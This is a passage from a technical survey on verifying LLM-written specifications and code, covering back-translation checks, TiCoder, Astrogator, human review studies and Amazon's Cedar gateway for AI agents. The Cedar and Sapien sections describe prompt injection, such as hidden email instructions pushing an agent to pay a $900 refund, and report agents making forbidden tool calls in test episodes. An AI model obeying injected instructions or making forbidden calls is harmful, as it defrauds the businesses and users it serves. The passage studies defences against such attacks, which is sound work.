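On the Dafny pairs, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications and rejected 94.5% of the faulty ones. If 100 of 1,000 specifications were faulty and the same rates applied, it would catch about 95 of the faulty ones, miss about five, and wrongly flag about 75 faithful ones. That would be a useful filter for a human reviewer, though almost half of its alarms would be false.

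The advantage over asking a language model directly whether the two match depends on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 8 to 10 points, averaged over faithful and faulty pairs. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91–95% with one direct question, and a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the specification added at most four points. In an earlier comparison that Amster and colleagues cite, which used the older model DeepSeek-V3 and real translation errors instead of planted ones, back-translation did worse than the direct question. Many of the planted errors are also crude, and in Isabelle and Rocq most just negate the whole statement.

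### Formalizing twice

Another approach is to have the language model write the specification several times and see whether the results agree. Simply choosing the most common version can fail badly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the largest index at which a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 specifications by Qwen3.6-Flash, only five were right, while eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1, so the mistaken version wins the vote. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1, but that version also accepts −1.

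Their method tries to prevent such repeated mistakes:

1. The language model writes ten specifications.
2. A program cuts them into fragments and builds two small formal languages from the pieces. Every original specification can be written in both languages, but with a different structure in each.
3. The language model formalizes the request again, ten times in each language.
4. An SMT solver looks for a specification in one language that is provably equivalent to one in the other. The method accepts only such matches.

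With Qwen3.6-Flash in thinking mode, these are the shares of accepted specifications that then passed tests for both weakness and overstrictness (the solver could leave up to a fifth of the right outputs undecided):

| How to choose what to accept | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every well-formed specification | 49% | 32% |
| Translate into English and back, and accept if equivalent | 76% | 43% |
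| Accept the largest group of equivalent specifications | 70% | 61% |
| Accept matches between the two languages | 81% | 69% |

The drawback is that the method usually accepts no specification. Averaged over three model settings, it accepted one for 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. Rejecting every candidate is often right, though, because only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had any correct specification among the first ten or so attempts.

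### Why agreement can mislead

All these checks, like differential testing, can miss *correlated errors*, because two results that contain the same mistake will agree. Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong specifications were wrong in exactly the same way. Using two languages reduced this rate modestly, from 25% to 22% on HumanEval+ and from 10% to 6% on LiveCodeBench.

In the earlier example, the user wants customers sorted by surname and expects those with the same surname to stay in their original order, but the request mentions only surnames. A language model would probably write code and annotations that ignore the original order, and the back-translation would read "the same customers, ordered by surname", which matches the request. Two separate formalizations would probably both leave the order of customers with the same surname unspecified and be provably equivalent, so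 every check would pass even though the user would get the wrong list.

Disagreement can be more informative. One HumanEval task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, and its description doesn't mention the empty word. In one of the two languages, eight of ten specifications gave "false" for the empty word, while in the other all ten gave "true". Analysing the request further couldn't settle which was right, but the conflict shows that the user needs to be asked which result they want for the empty word.

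### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no AI system can translate faithfully in general. Their example runs as follows:

1. Take a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, *p*, let *n* be the smallest natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
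2. Let *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and claim that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.
3. The algebra is trivial, but the claim is meaningless if no such *n* exists. A faithful translator would then have to refuse.
4. With nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial in a suitable list whether *n* exists. This would be true even of an algorithm that could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops.

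Lean gives no warning in such cases. If *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, the equation has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*, so the required *n* does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the translation gets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the proof. A specification for "the first position of this value in the list" could go wrong the same way, by requiring the answer 0 when the value is absent.

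The theorem rules out a perfect, fully automatic translator, which *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) describes as a procedure that always decides whether a faithful translation exists and finds it when it does. The argument doesn't depend on the translator being a language model, so a person following fixed rules would face the same limit.

This impossibility result does not rule out a translator that is right about nearly every request people make, or one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Mutation testing is similarly useful even though no algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant. A translator could also write "such an *n* exists" into the theorem as an explicit assumption, where a reviewer would see it. For ordinary software, the missing fact is usually much simpler, such as whether a list can be empty.

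The practical failures that Bastounis and colleagues describe are more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy examined one book and could not find any statement without a fatal error, although Meta had counted 56% of that book's target statements as done. This is one reader's report on one book, but it is consistent with the translating and checking systems making correlated errors.

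Their main example, from OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, matters less for software. A lemma in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Lean still establishes the final theorem, but it does not confirm the paper's argument at that step. Mathematicians want to understand the argument, whereas someone who runs a verified program mainly needs the right theorem and a valid proof.

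In the Java study, a verifier determined which outputs each specification accepts, and two people rated 100 of the specifications. Nobody checked whether the Java methods did what their users wanted. For claimcheck, provers or logical arguments confirmed that the rewritten specifications kept their meaning, but language models made every judgement about the English requests. Dai and colleagues used a solver to prove that pairs of specifications were equivalent and examined an ambiguous case by hand, but nobody asked a user which reading was right.

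## Asking the user what was meant: TiCoder and readable specifications

Automatic measures can expose a weak or inconsistent specification, but only the user knows whether it describes the right program. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a user who wants one copy of each number expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while a user who wants to discard every number that occurs more than once expects [1, 3, 4]. Language models typically keep one copy, and nothing in the request suggests that this could be wrong.

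A postcondition makes the choice explicit. For the user who wants repeated numbers gone, Lahiri's version reads, with different names:

```
assert all(items.count(v) == 1 for v in out)
assert all(v in out for v in items if items.count(v) == 1)
```

The output must contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no others. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4]. But it accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], because it doesn't limit how often a number may occur in the output, and [4, 3, 1], because it ignores order. Someone who skimmed the two lines could easily approve them without noticing either problem.

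### One example at a time

TiCoder, a research tool developed at Microsoft, shows the user concrete examples instead. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe these steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly.
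4. The user answers that the proposed output is right, wrong or undefined (meaning that the function need not handle this input).
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and returns to step 3.

The user gets a ranked list of the remaining programs and a set of approved tests, which can stay in the project to catch later mistakes.

If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is the smaller number divided by the larger. The score ranges from 0, when all candidates agree, to 1, when they split evenly. Crashes don't count towards the score, so TiCoder can ask the user a question whose answer eliminates no candidates. In one task, the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference solution also crashed, so the correct answer was "undefined" and TiCoder could not discard anything.

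### How many questions it takes

Suppose the candidates for "remove duplicates" follow four readings:

| Reading | Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Output for [4, 2, 3, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [4, 2, 3, 1] |
| Keep the last copy | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [4, 3, 2, 1] |
| Keep one copy and sort | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| Discard repeated numbers | [1, 3, 4] | [4, 3, 1] |

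Two questions are always enough to tell the four readings apart. The first asks whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4], which is true under two of the readings. If the user says yes, asking whether [4, 2, 3, 2, 1] should become [4, 2, 3, 1] separates keeping the first copy from sorting. If the user says no, asking whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4] separates the other two.

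A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of readings, so telling *n* readings apart takes log₂ *n* questions, rounded up, if every split is even. With even splits, 100 readings take seven questions and 1,000 take ten. If each question singles out just one reading, 100 readings can take 99 questions. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a tool for image-editing programs that offers several answers at once, each for a different reading. With four answers that split the readings evenly, 100 readings would take four questions.

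These counts assume that users never answer wrongly. If they get 5% of the answers wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in seven questions is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, and a single mistake can eliminate every correct program.

Asking more questions can't produce the behavior the user wants if no candidate program implements it. Suppose a user wants to remove a number only when it comes directly after an equal one, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] stays unchanged. The user answers "no" to [1, 2, 3, 4] and "no" to [1, 3, 4], which leaves only the program that keeps the last copy, and that program is also wrong. A test proposing the unchanged list would reveal the problem, but every candidate fails that test, so TiCoder scores it 0 and doesn't prioritize it.

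Generating more candidates helps somewhat. If one program in fifty follows the intended reading, the probability that 100 independent attempts all miss it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. But Lahiri notes that this takes a lot of computation for long programs, and attempts by the same language model are not really independent.

Fakhoury and colleagues simulated users by having correct reference programs answer TiCoder's questions on 427 short Python exercises. Without questions, GPT-4-32k, a 2023 language model, wrote a correct program 67% of the time. One question raised this to 82%, and five raised it to 84%. More questions could not have raised it above 87%, because only that share of exercises had a correct program among the 100 candidate programs.

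### Fifteen programmers and three tasks

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. For each of three short tasks, the participants had to find the correct program among five, or report that there was none. Four of the programs were faulty ones by GPT-3.5, and the fifth was a reference solution. Each participant used a different version of the assistant for each task:

| Version | Correct judgements | Mental load (0–100) | Average time |
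|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| First has the user approve or reject two tests | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| First has the user fill in the output of two tests | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load are statistically significant. The rise to 64% and the differences in time are not.

TiCoder gets more information when the user fills in the output. In the example above, the user's output for [4, 2, 3, 2, 1] would separate all four readings at once, and an output that no candidate produces would show that a reading was missing. But filling in the output gives people more room for error. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When participants saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the proposed answer 0, all of them approved it. When they had to supply the answer, half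 wrote 3, which eliminated every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it.

The study was small, and its design favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the faulty programs. That left only three or four programs, so even a random guess was more likely to succeed, though not by nearly enough to explain 84%. Most participants were doctoral students, although Lahiri calls them professional developers. Every task was a single function, and participants could not edit the code or the request.

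A more basic limit is that the researchers took the requests from an existing benchmark and explained them to anyone who was unsure. The study therefore measured how well people recognise correct code for somebody else's request, not whether TiCoder's questions help users discover that their own request is ambiguous.

### Confirming a query that reads like English

A few approved examples leave most inputs open. Astrogator, by Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, instead has the user confirm a formal statement that covers the whole task. It works for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing servers. For a request to move a file, the user would see this formal query:

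```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

Here "remote" means the managed server, and "controller" means the machine that runs Ansible. A language model writes the Ansible program from the original request. A verifier then works out symbolically how the query and the program would each change the server, and checks whether the program does what the query requires.

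The query omits details that a user may not know. For example, a query to install NumPy only has to contain "numpy", and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the right package name for each operating system.

The word "remote" resolves an ambiguity. A request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying within the server, from the controller to the server, or from the server to the controller. The researchers meant a copy within the server, but all six language models they tried copied from the controller. A tool like TiCoder looks for disagreement between candidates, so it would have had nothing to ask about. The formal query has to state both locations, so the user can see which reading it uses.

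In the evaluation, the six language models, all from 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. The researchers tested the programs, mostly on virtual machines, and judged 334 (27%) correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Of the programs it accepted, 80% were correct.

Most of the 70 incorrect programs the verifier accepted came from a single task, copying a file within the server. In 49 cases, the program did something else, typically copying from the controller, which gives the right result only if the controller has a file with the same contents. The verifier lists such assumptions so that the user can reject them, but the evaluation did not include this step. Across all tasks, 61 of the 70 programs depended on an extra assumption. If users had rejected those 61 and no correct programs, 97% of the accepted programs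 would have been correct.

No one has yet tested whether users can tell that a query is wrong. The researchers wrote all 21 queries by hand, and no users took part. In the full system they envisage, a language model would write the query, so the user would also have to catch mistakes there. The approach needs a narrow subject, such as files, users and packages. Councilman and colleagues expect that a similar query language for Python or C would either cover too little or fill up with technical detail.

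### How well people read specifications

Experiments on reading specifications give little reason to assume that users would catch a wrong query. In *STL*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey the rules.

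On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they mostly failed to notice when the rules allowed a loss. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred an English version of the rules to the formulas, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

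This task is harder than explaining what a formula means, because it requires thinking through every plan the rules allow. But reviewing a program's specification requires similar reasoning, since the reviewer must ask whether *every* program that satisfies it would be acceptable.

People do better when they only have to translate short formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, a related notation. Across three rounds, 15–24% of the translations into English were wrong, compared with 28–47% of those from English into logic. Half the students in one round and nine of eleven in another overlooked that, in this logic, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually. These results favour having a language model write the formula and a person read it, although the researchers, who did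 best, still misread about one formula in seven.

A later experiment comes closest to testing how well people review specifications written by AI. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with postconditions that older language models had written. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgements of each. More experienced programmers did not do detectably better.

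The largest gap was for a function that returns the common elements of two lists. For the correct postcondition, 92% of judgements were right, but only 10% identified the incorrect one. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the incorrect postcondition rejects the right answer, [1], because it compares it with [1, 1]. "Correct" in this study means only that a postcondition never rejects a right answer. The correct postcondition still accepts an empty list for any two inputs. Expert reviewers missed the same weakness in GPT-4's Dafny specification for this task.

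Plain-language comments gave no overall benefit, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. When a comment left out one of the postcondition's conditions, people were significantly less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

If 20 of 100 specifications were faulty and reviewers performed as these programmers did, they would accept about 59 of the 80 good specifications and 10 of the 20 faulty ones. About 15% of the accepted specifications would still be faulty, down from 20% before review, and the reviewers would have rejected about a quarter of the good ones. Reviewers who know the project and have more time might do better, but real specifications are usually longer than one assertion.

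A proof therefore shifts review from the code to the specification. The specification is often much shorter, which helps, but people may misread it. A proof can even make a misreading more harmful if the word "verified" discourages people from examining the code.

### What to show a reviewer

None of these experiments compares examples with formal text on the same task, so any ranking is tentative. The TiCoder study gives examples the strongest support so far. Programmers also use examples without being prompted. Kaufman and Murali had ten programmers think aloud while judging postconditions. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer judged a postcondition wrong, they had worked through an input on which it failed, mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. A tool that supplies such inputs could also help reviewers who have not suspected an error.

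Plain language is easier to read but can omit a condition without the reader noticing. Astrogator reduces this risk because the verifier uses the same text that the user reads, rather than a separate restatement that could differ from it. Formal text is the only one of the three that states exactly what a proof establishes, and a better notation might make it easier to read. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) plans to compare Lean with another notation on five specifications but has no results yet.

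For now, it is probably most sensible to give the formal text to the verifier and show the user examples that some plausible versions of it accept and others reject. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing example runs alongside the rules and letting people choose between several specifications instead of approving one. For the remove-duplicates postcondition, a tool could compare it with a stricter version, find that only the original accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], and ask whether that output is acceptable. The user could reject it at once without reading either formula. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest extending TiCoder to postconditions but have not tested this.

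In the TiCoder study, a machine ran the tests and people judged the examples and the remaining programs. The study did not check whether the questions help users with their own requests. Astrogator's verifier compared programs with queries that the researchers wrote, and nobody tested whether users would notice a wrong query. In the reading experiments, people judged specifications whose faults the researchers already knew. These experiments did not measure how many faults reviewers miss in real projects.

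## Rules enforced outside the language model: Amazon's Cedar

The checks described so far apply to a program before anyone relies on it. But an AI agent that serves customers often writes no program. It decides step by step which tool to call, such as one that looks up an order or pays a refund, and nobody can review those decisions in advance. Telling the agent the rules reduces forbidden calls but does not reliably prevent them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports on an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 in test episodes designed to provoke such calls. The agent made them in over 98% of episodes without the rules and in 13–15% with the rules in its prompt.

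A firmer approach is to enforce the rules outside the language model. A language model only produces text. Ordinary software has to turn that text into a tool call, and that software can block the call. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Amazon's cloud division AWS recommends treating the language model as untrusted, because language models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. An attacker can exploit this with *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The rules that AWS enforces on agents are written in Cedar, an open-source language it developed for access rules.

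### One refund rule and three calls

AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents, includes a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS made rule checking at this gateway generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once a customer attaches rules, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only John may process refunds, and only of "$500 or less". Slightly shortened, the rule reads:

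```
permit(
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The principal is the user on whose behalf the agent acts, the action is the tool call, and `context.input` holds the call's parameters. Suppose John's agent makes three calls:

- It requests a refund of $120. The user, the tool and the gateway match, and 120 is less than 500. The gateway passes the call on, and the tool pays the refund.
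- It reads an email with hidden instructions and requests a refund of $900. The condition on the amount is false, no other rule permits the call, and the gateway refuses it. The tool never runs, however convincing the email was.
- It requests a refund of exactly $500. The gateway refuses this too, because the rule has "<" where the English requirement needs "≤".

The third refusal comes from a mistake in AWS's documentation. The rule given there is an example of an overstrict specification, and the gateway enforces it as written.

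The language model supplies the amount, so the rule has to limit it. The user's details come from a login token that the language model cannot change. Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which override any `permit`. A company could use one to block refunds more than 90 days after the order. If the rules would refuse every call to some tool, the gateway leaves that tool out of the list it shows the agent.

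### How AWS checks Cedar itself

A bug in the engine that evaluates these rules could allow calls that the rules forbid. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for preventing this, called *verification-guided development*. The team wrote a formal model of Cedar in Lean, proved theorems about it, and wrote the production engine separately in Rust, then tested the two against each other.

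The formal model has 1,673 lines, with 5,714 lines of proof, while the production code has 15,693. The proofs establish seven properties:

- A matching `forbid` rule always leads to a refusal.
- The engine refuses a request that no `permit` rule matches.
- Every allowed request has a `permit` rule that justifies it.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- The engine can skip rules it has classed as irrelevant without changing the decision.
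- A rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error.
- Every function eventually stops.

The sixth property matters because Cedar ignores a rule that fails with an error. If a `forbid` rule misspells an attribute's name, Cedar silently ignores the prohibition unless the validator catches the mistake first.

None of these theorems covers the Rust code directly. Disselkoen and colleagues considered running compiled Lean in production, but few developers know Lean, and the C code that Lean generates would have been hard to debug. They also judged the tools for verifying Rust too limited at the time. Instead, they generate millions of inputs and compare the Rust code's answers with the Lean model's, testing each target for six hours every day. For parts without a formal model, such as the parser, they use property-based tests.

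| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the formal model | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Comparing the formal model with the Rust code | 10 | The two measured the length of a string differently |
| Property-based tests of the parser and formatter | 8 | The formatter deleted comments |
| Property-based tests of the validator | 3 | The validator ignored part of some type names |

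Some of the disagreements exposed mistakes in the formal model, which wrongly rejected certain internet addresses. The disagreement about strings was over what a string's length was intended to mean, since it can be the number of bytes, character codes or visible characters. The team dropped the feature because it would have confused users.

How well random testing works depends heavily on how the inputs are generated. If the generator picks rules and requests independently, most rules refer to things that don't exist, and the tests mainly exercise the error handling. The team generates a consistent set of types first, then data, rules and requests that fit them. Even so, about a third of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false".

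Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the testing missed. Three, including the one that kept the validator from stopping, needed inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce. Three involved malformed input, which the generators didn't produce, and three were in functions that no test called. The proof and the tests complemented each other, since the attempt to prove termination exposed a bug that months of random inputs might have missed.

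Developers also use Cedar through other software, which the proofs don't cover. In 2026, researchers disclosed serious flaws in two such packages. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a package for web servers that let attackers get around the rules by manipulating the query part of a web address. Cedar's Java package could confuse two kinds of data when passing a request to the Rust engine, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026). It also failed to escape some text, so an attacker could insert Cedar expressions through the input (OSV's *CVE-2026-55773*, 2026). Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were also in such surrounding code.

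### Asking a solver what the rules permit

Even a perfect engine will enforce bad rules. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, which makes it possible to translate every rule into a logical formula and have an SMT solver examine it. The solver can find three kinds of mistake without knowing what the company wants:

- **Contradictions.** A rule requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it never permits anything. The author meant "or".
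- **Excess permission.** A rule permits an order of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, which covers every order.
- **Conflicts.** One rule permits Gold customers refunds under $100, and another forbids them refunds under $500. The second rule cancels the first.

The solver can also compare two versions of the rules. In an example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless they contain limited-edition products. Somebody changes the exception to "limited-edition products *and* more than 200 items". The added condition looks stricter. If *q* is the quantity and *L* means that the order contains a limited-edition product, the two versions are

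- old: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*
- new: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200).

The solver looks for an order that the new version permits and the old one does not. Such an order must satisfy *L* and 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200, so an order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, now gets the discount. The tool reports the change as "more permissive", and a person has to decide whether that was the aim. None of these checks would flag the refund rule that refuses exactly $500, because that rule is consistent and neither permits nor refuses everything.

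### When a language model drafts the rules

AWS also lets administrators describe rules in plain English. A language model translates them into Cedar, and the validator and solver return any errors for correction. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, show why a draft can pass such general checks and still be wrong. Their example is a musician who shares an album through a website, with the rule "Band members may download any track." A language model might give every user a role and write

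```
principal.role == "band member"
```

This is valid Cedar, and it permits some requests and refuses others. But it lets a member of *any* band download the album. The correct condition checks whether the user belongs to the album's own band.

AutoCedar first builds a target for the rules to meet. It splits the requirements into single conditions, and a reviewer (a person or another language model) approves each one. From these it computes a set of requests *F* that the rules must permit and a larger set *C* that they may permit. A language model then drafts the rules, and the solver checks that the set *P* of permitted requests satisfies

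*F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *C*.

If the check fails, the solver returns an example request, and the system tells the language model whether to tighten or loosen the draft.

The researchers tested this on 200 requirements for which they had correct rules. Rules that GPT-6-Luna drafted directly were equivalent to the correct ones in 66% of cases, compared with 89% when AutoCedar used the same model. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish. In the other 19 failures, the rules met a target that was itself wrong, so the error was in the specification, as in vericoding. In 17 of those, the target required access that the correct rules deny. The requirements were more explicit than real documents tend to be, so both figures are probably optimistic.

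### What a single call does not show

A rule checks a tool call but not the reason for it. According to AWS, the only context a rule normally gets is the tool's input parameters. If those parameters are the same, the rule gives the same result for a $120 refund to a customer with a broken kettle and one to a fraudster.

Permitted calls can also add up to something the rules were meant to prevent. The example rule blocks a $900 refund but permits two refunds of $450. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, point out that Cedar keeps no memory between calls, so it can't by itself limit a running total or require one step before another. A company could have the refund tool track the total, but that would put part of the rule back in the tool's code.

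Google's Sapien adds this memory. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, consider the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The right recipient and amount are unknown until the agent has read the account history. Before the agent starts, a separate language model, which sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, writes a rule for this one task. In simplified form it might be:

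```
list_transactions@t . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sender_in_t),
                                 amount=PREDICATE(amount_in_t))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@t` stores the result of the first call under the name `t`. The agent must read the transactions first. It may then send money only to a sender listed in them, and only in an amount listed in them. The expression contains only one payment, so Sapien would block a second one.

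Even these rules can't check most content. One test task was to summarize interview feedback in a file, and the attacker's goal was to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire". The agent has to write that file to do its job, so a rule that permits the task also permits the attack. More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out also depended on the meaning of the content.

Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how a Cedar rule can now compare a classifier's score, between 0 and 1, with a threshold. Although the comparison is exact, the score may be wrong, so the guarantee no longer holds for everything the language model might write.

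### How much useful work the rules block

Tiffany and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and hundreds of tools. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and asked whether *any* permitted sequence of calls reaches the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task, also drafted by a language model.

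| Tasks and rules | Attacks ruled out | Effect on completed tasks | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no rules | 0% | – | 12–62 s |
| AgentDojo, list of tools | 83–87% | 0–2 fewer of 97 | 30–62 s |
| AgentDojo, Sapien | 93–95% | 1–5 fewer of 97 | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon, no rules | 0% | – | 548 s |
| Toolathlon, list of tools | 32% | Fewer than with Sapien | 577 s |
| Toolathlon, Sapien | 65% | Within 4% of no rules | 679 s |

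The ranges cover four language models from 2026, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

On the longer tasks, the more detailed rules were more secure than the list and blocked less work. A list can only allow a tool for every use or for none. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to complete an emailed to-do list, and one item required a reply. The list of permitted tools excluded sending email as too risky, so the task failed. Sapien permitted one email, addressed only to the sender. Sapien's failures often came from wrong guesses about data it had not seen. One rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury".

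Mondl and colleagues had language models turn an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents into Cedar, then applied the rules to recorded runs. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94–100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The researchers present this as broad coverage of the policy, but an agent that can almost never write to a record is of little use to a hospital. Two of the rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have taken these steps after a refusal, but recorded runs can't show that. The researchers did not measure usefulness, and they warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

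*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) covers the same policy more selectively. Its researchers coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand and left the rest unenforced. Violations of those 23 fell from 23% of ordinary runs to none, and the researchers report no loss of usefulness. Some requirements depend on judgement that no such rule can express.

The trade-off also depends on the tools. A call to a payment tool includes the recipient and amount, but a tool that runs any Python program takes code whose effects are hard to predict. Tiffany and colleagues removed such a tool from the tests. For agents that type commands into a terminal, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) found that engines limited to yes-or-no facts often gave low security, low usefulness or both.

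### Constraining code while a language model writes it

Developers can also apply a constraint earlier, while a language model is writing code. It writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of likely next tokens. In *type-constrained decoding*, a checker removes every token after which the program could no longer be completed without a type error. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a checker for much of the language TypeScript. In one of their examples, `num` is a number and the code so far ends with

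```
parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` expects text, but its argument here began with a number. CodeLlama 34B, a 2023 language model, continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The checker rejects that continuation and permits `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

On two sets of short exercises, the method removed 75% and 52% of the compilation errors. When the language models wrote code from a description, the share of correct programs rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, since code can have the right types and still do the wrong thing. Generation took 39–52% longer.

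For these results, the researchers kept every program that compiled without the constraint and used the constraint only to regenerate the rest. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied it to every program, and the benefit disappeared. With Qwen2.5 32B, a 2024 language model, the share of correct programs on one set fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. Even the share that compiled fell, because the model ran out of time or tokens before finishing some programs.

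The checker was too strict. It rejected calls to functions defined later in the file, which TypeScript allows. In one exercise, the language model was about to call `isPalindrome` and define it afterwards. The checker blocked the unknown name after `is`, so the language model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

Biagiola and colleagues tested this explanation on TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A checker that accepted all of TOML improved results by 2.5% for a large language model and by up to 54% for a small one. When they removed features from the checker, performance fell by as much as 97%. A constraint on decoding is therefore worth using all the time only if it accepts nearly everything the language model might correctly write, and otherwise it works better as a fallback.

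In *proof-carrying code*, an older idea, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, apply this to code written by language models. The code can perform dangerous operations, such as opening or writing a file, only by calling a fixed set of functions with preconditions. The language model must prove that each call meets the function's preconditions, and Dafny checks the proof.

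They tried this on one task, adding a file name to the path of a user's documents folder. GPT-4's ordinary Python version accepted the name `../../etc/passwd`, which leads outside the documents folder because each `..` moves up one folder. In the Dafny version, the function that joins paths had a precondition forbidding such patterns. GPT-4 produced code that passed on the first attempt, using about 3,350 tokens.

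It did so by giving its own function a matching precondition, which leaves the calling code to ensure that the name has been checked. If all the calling code is verified too, some part of the program must eventually check the name, but an unverified caller can skip the check. The researchers wrote the preconditions by hand, and one task is little evidence of how often the method would work. Like Cedar's gateway, the method protects only operations that go through the checked interface, but it can reject unsafe code before the code runs.

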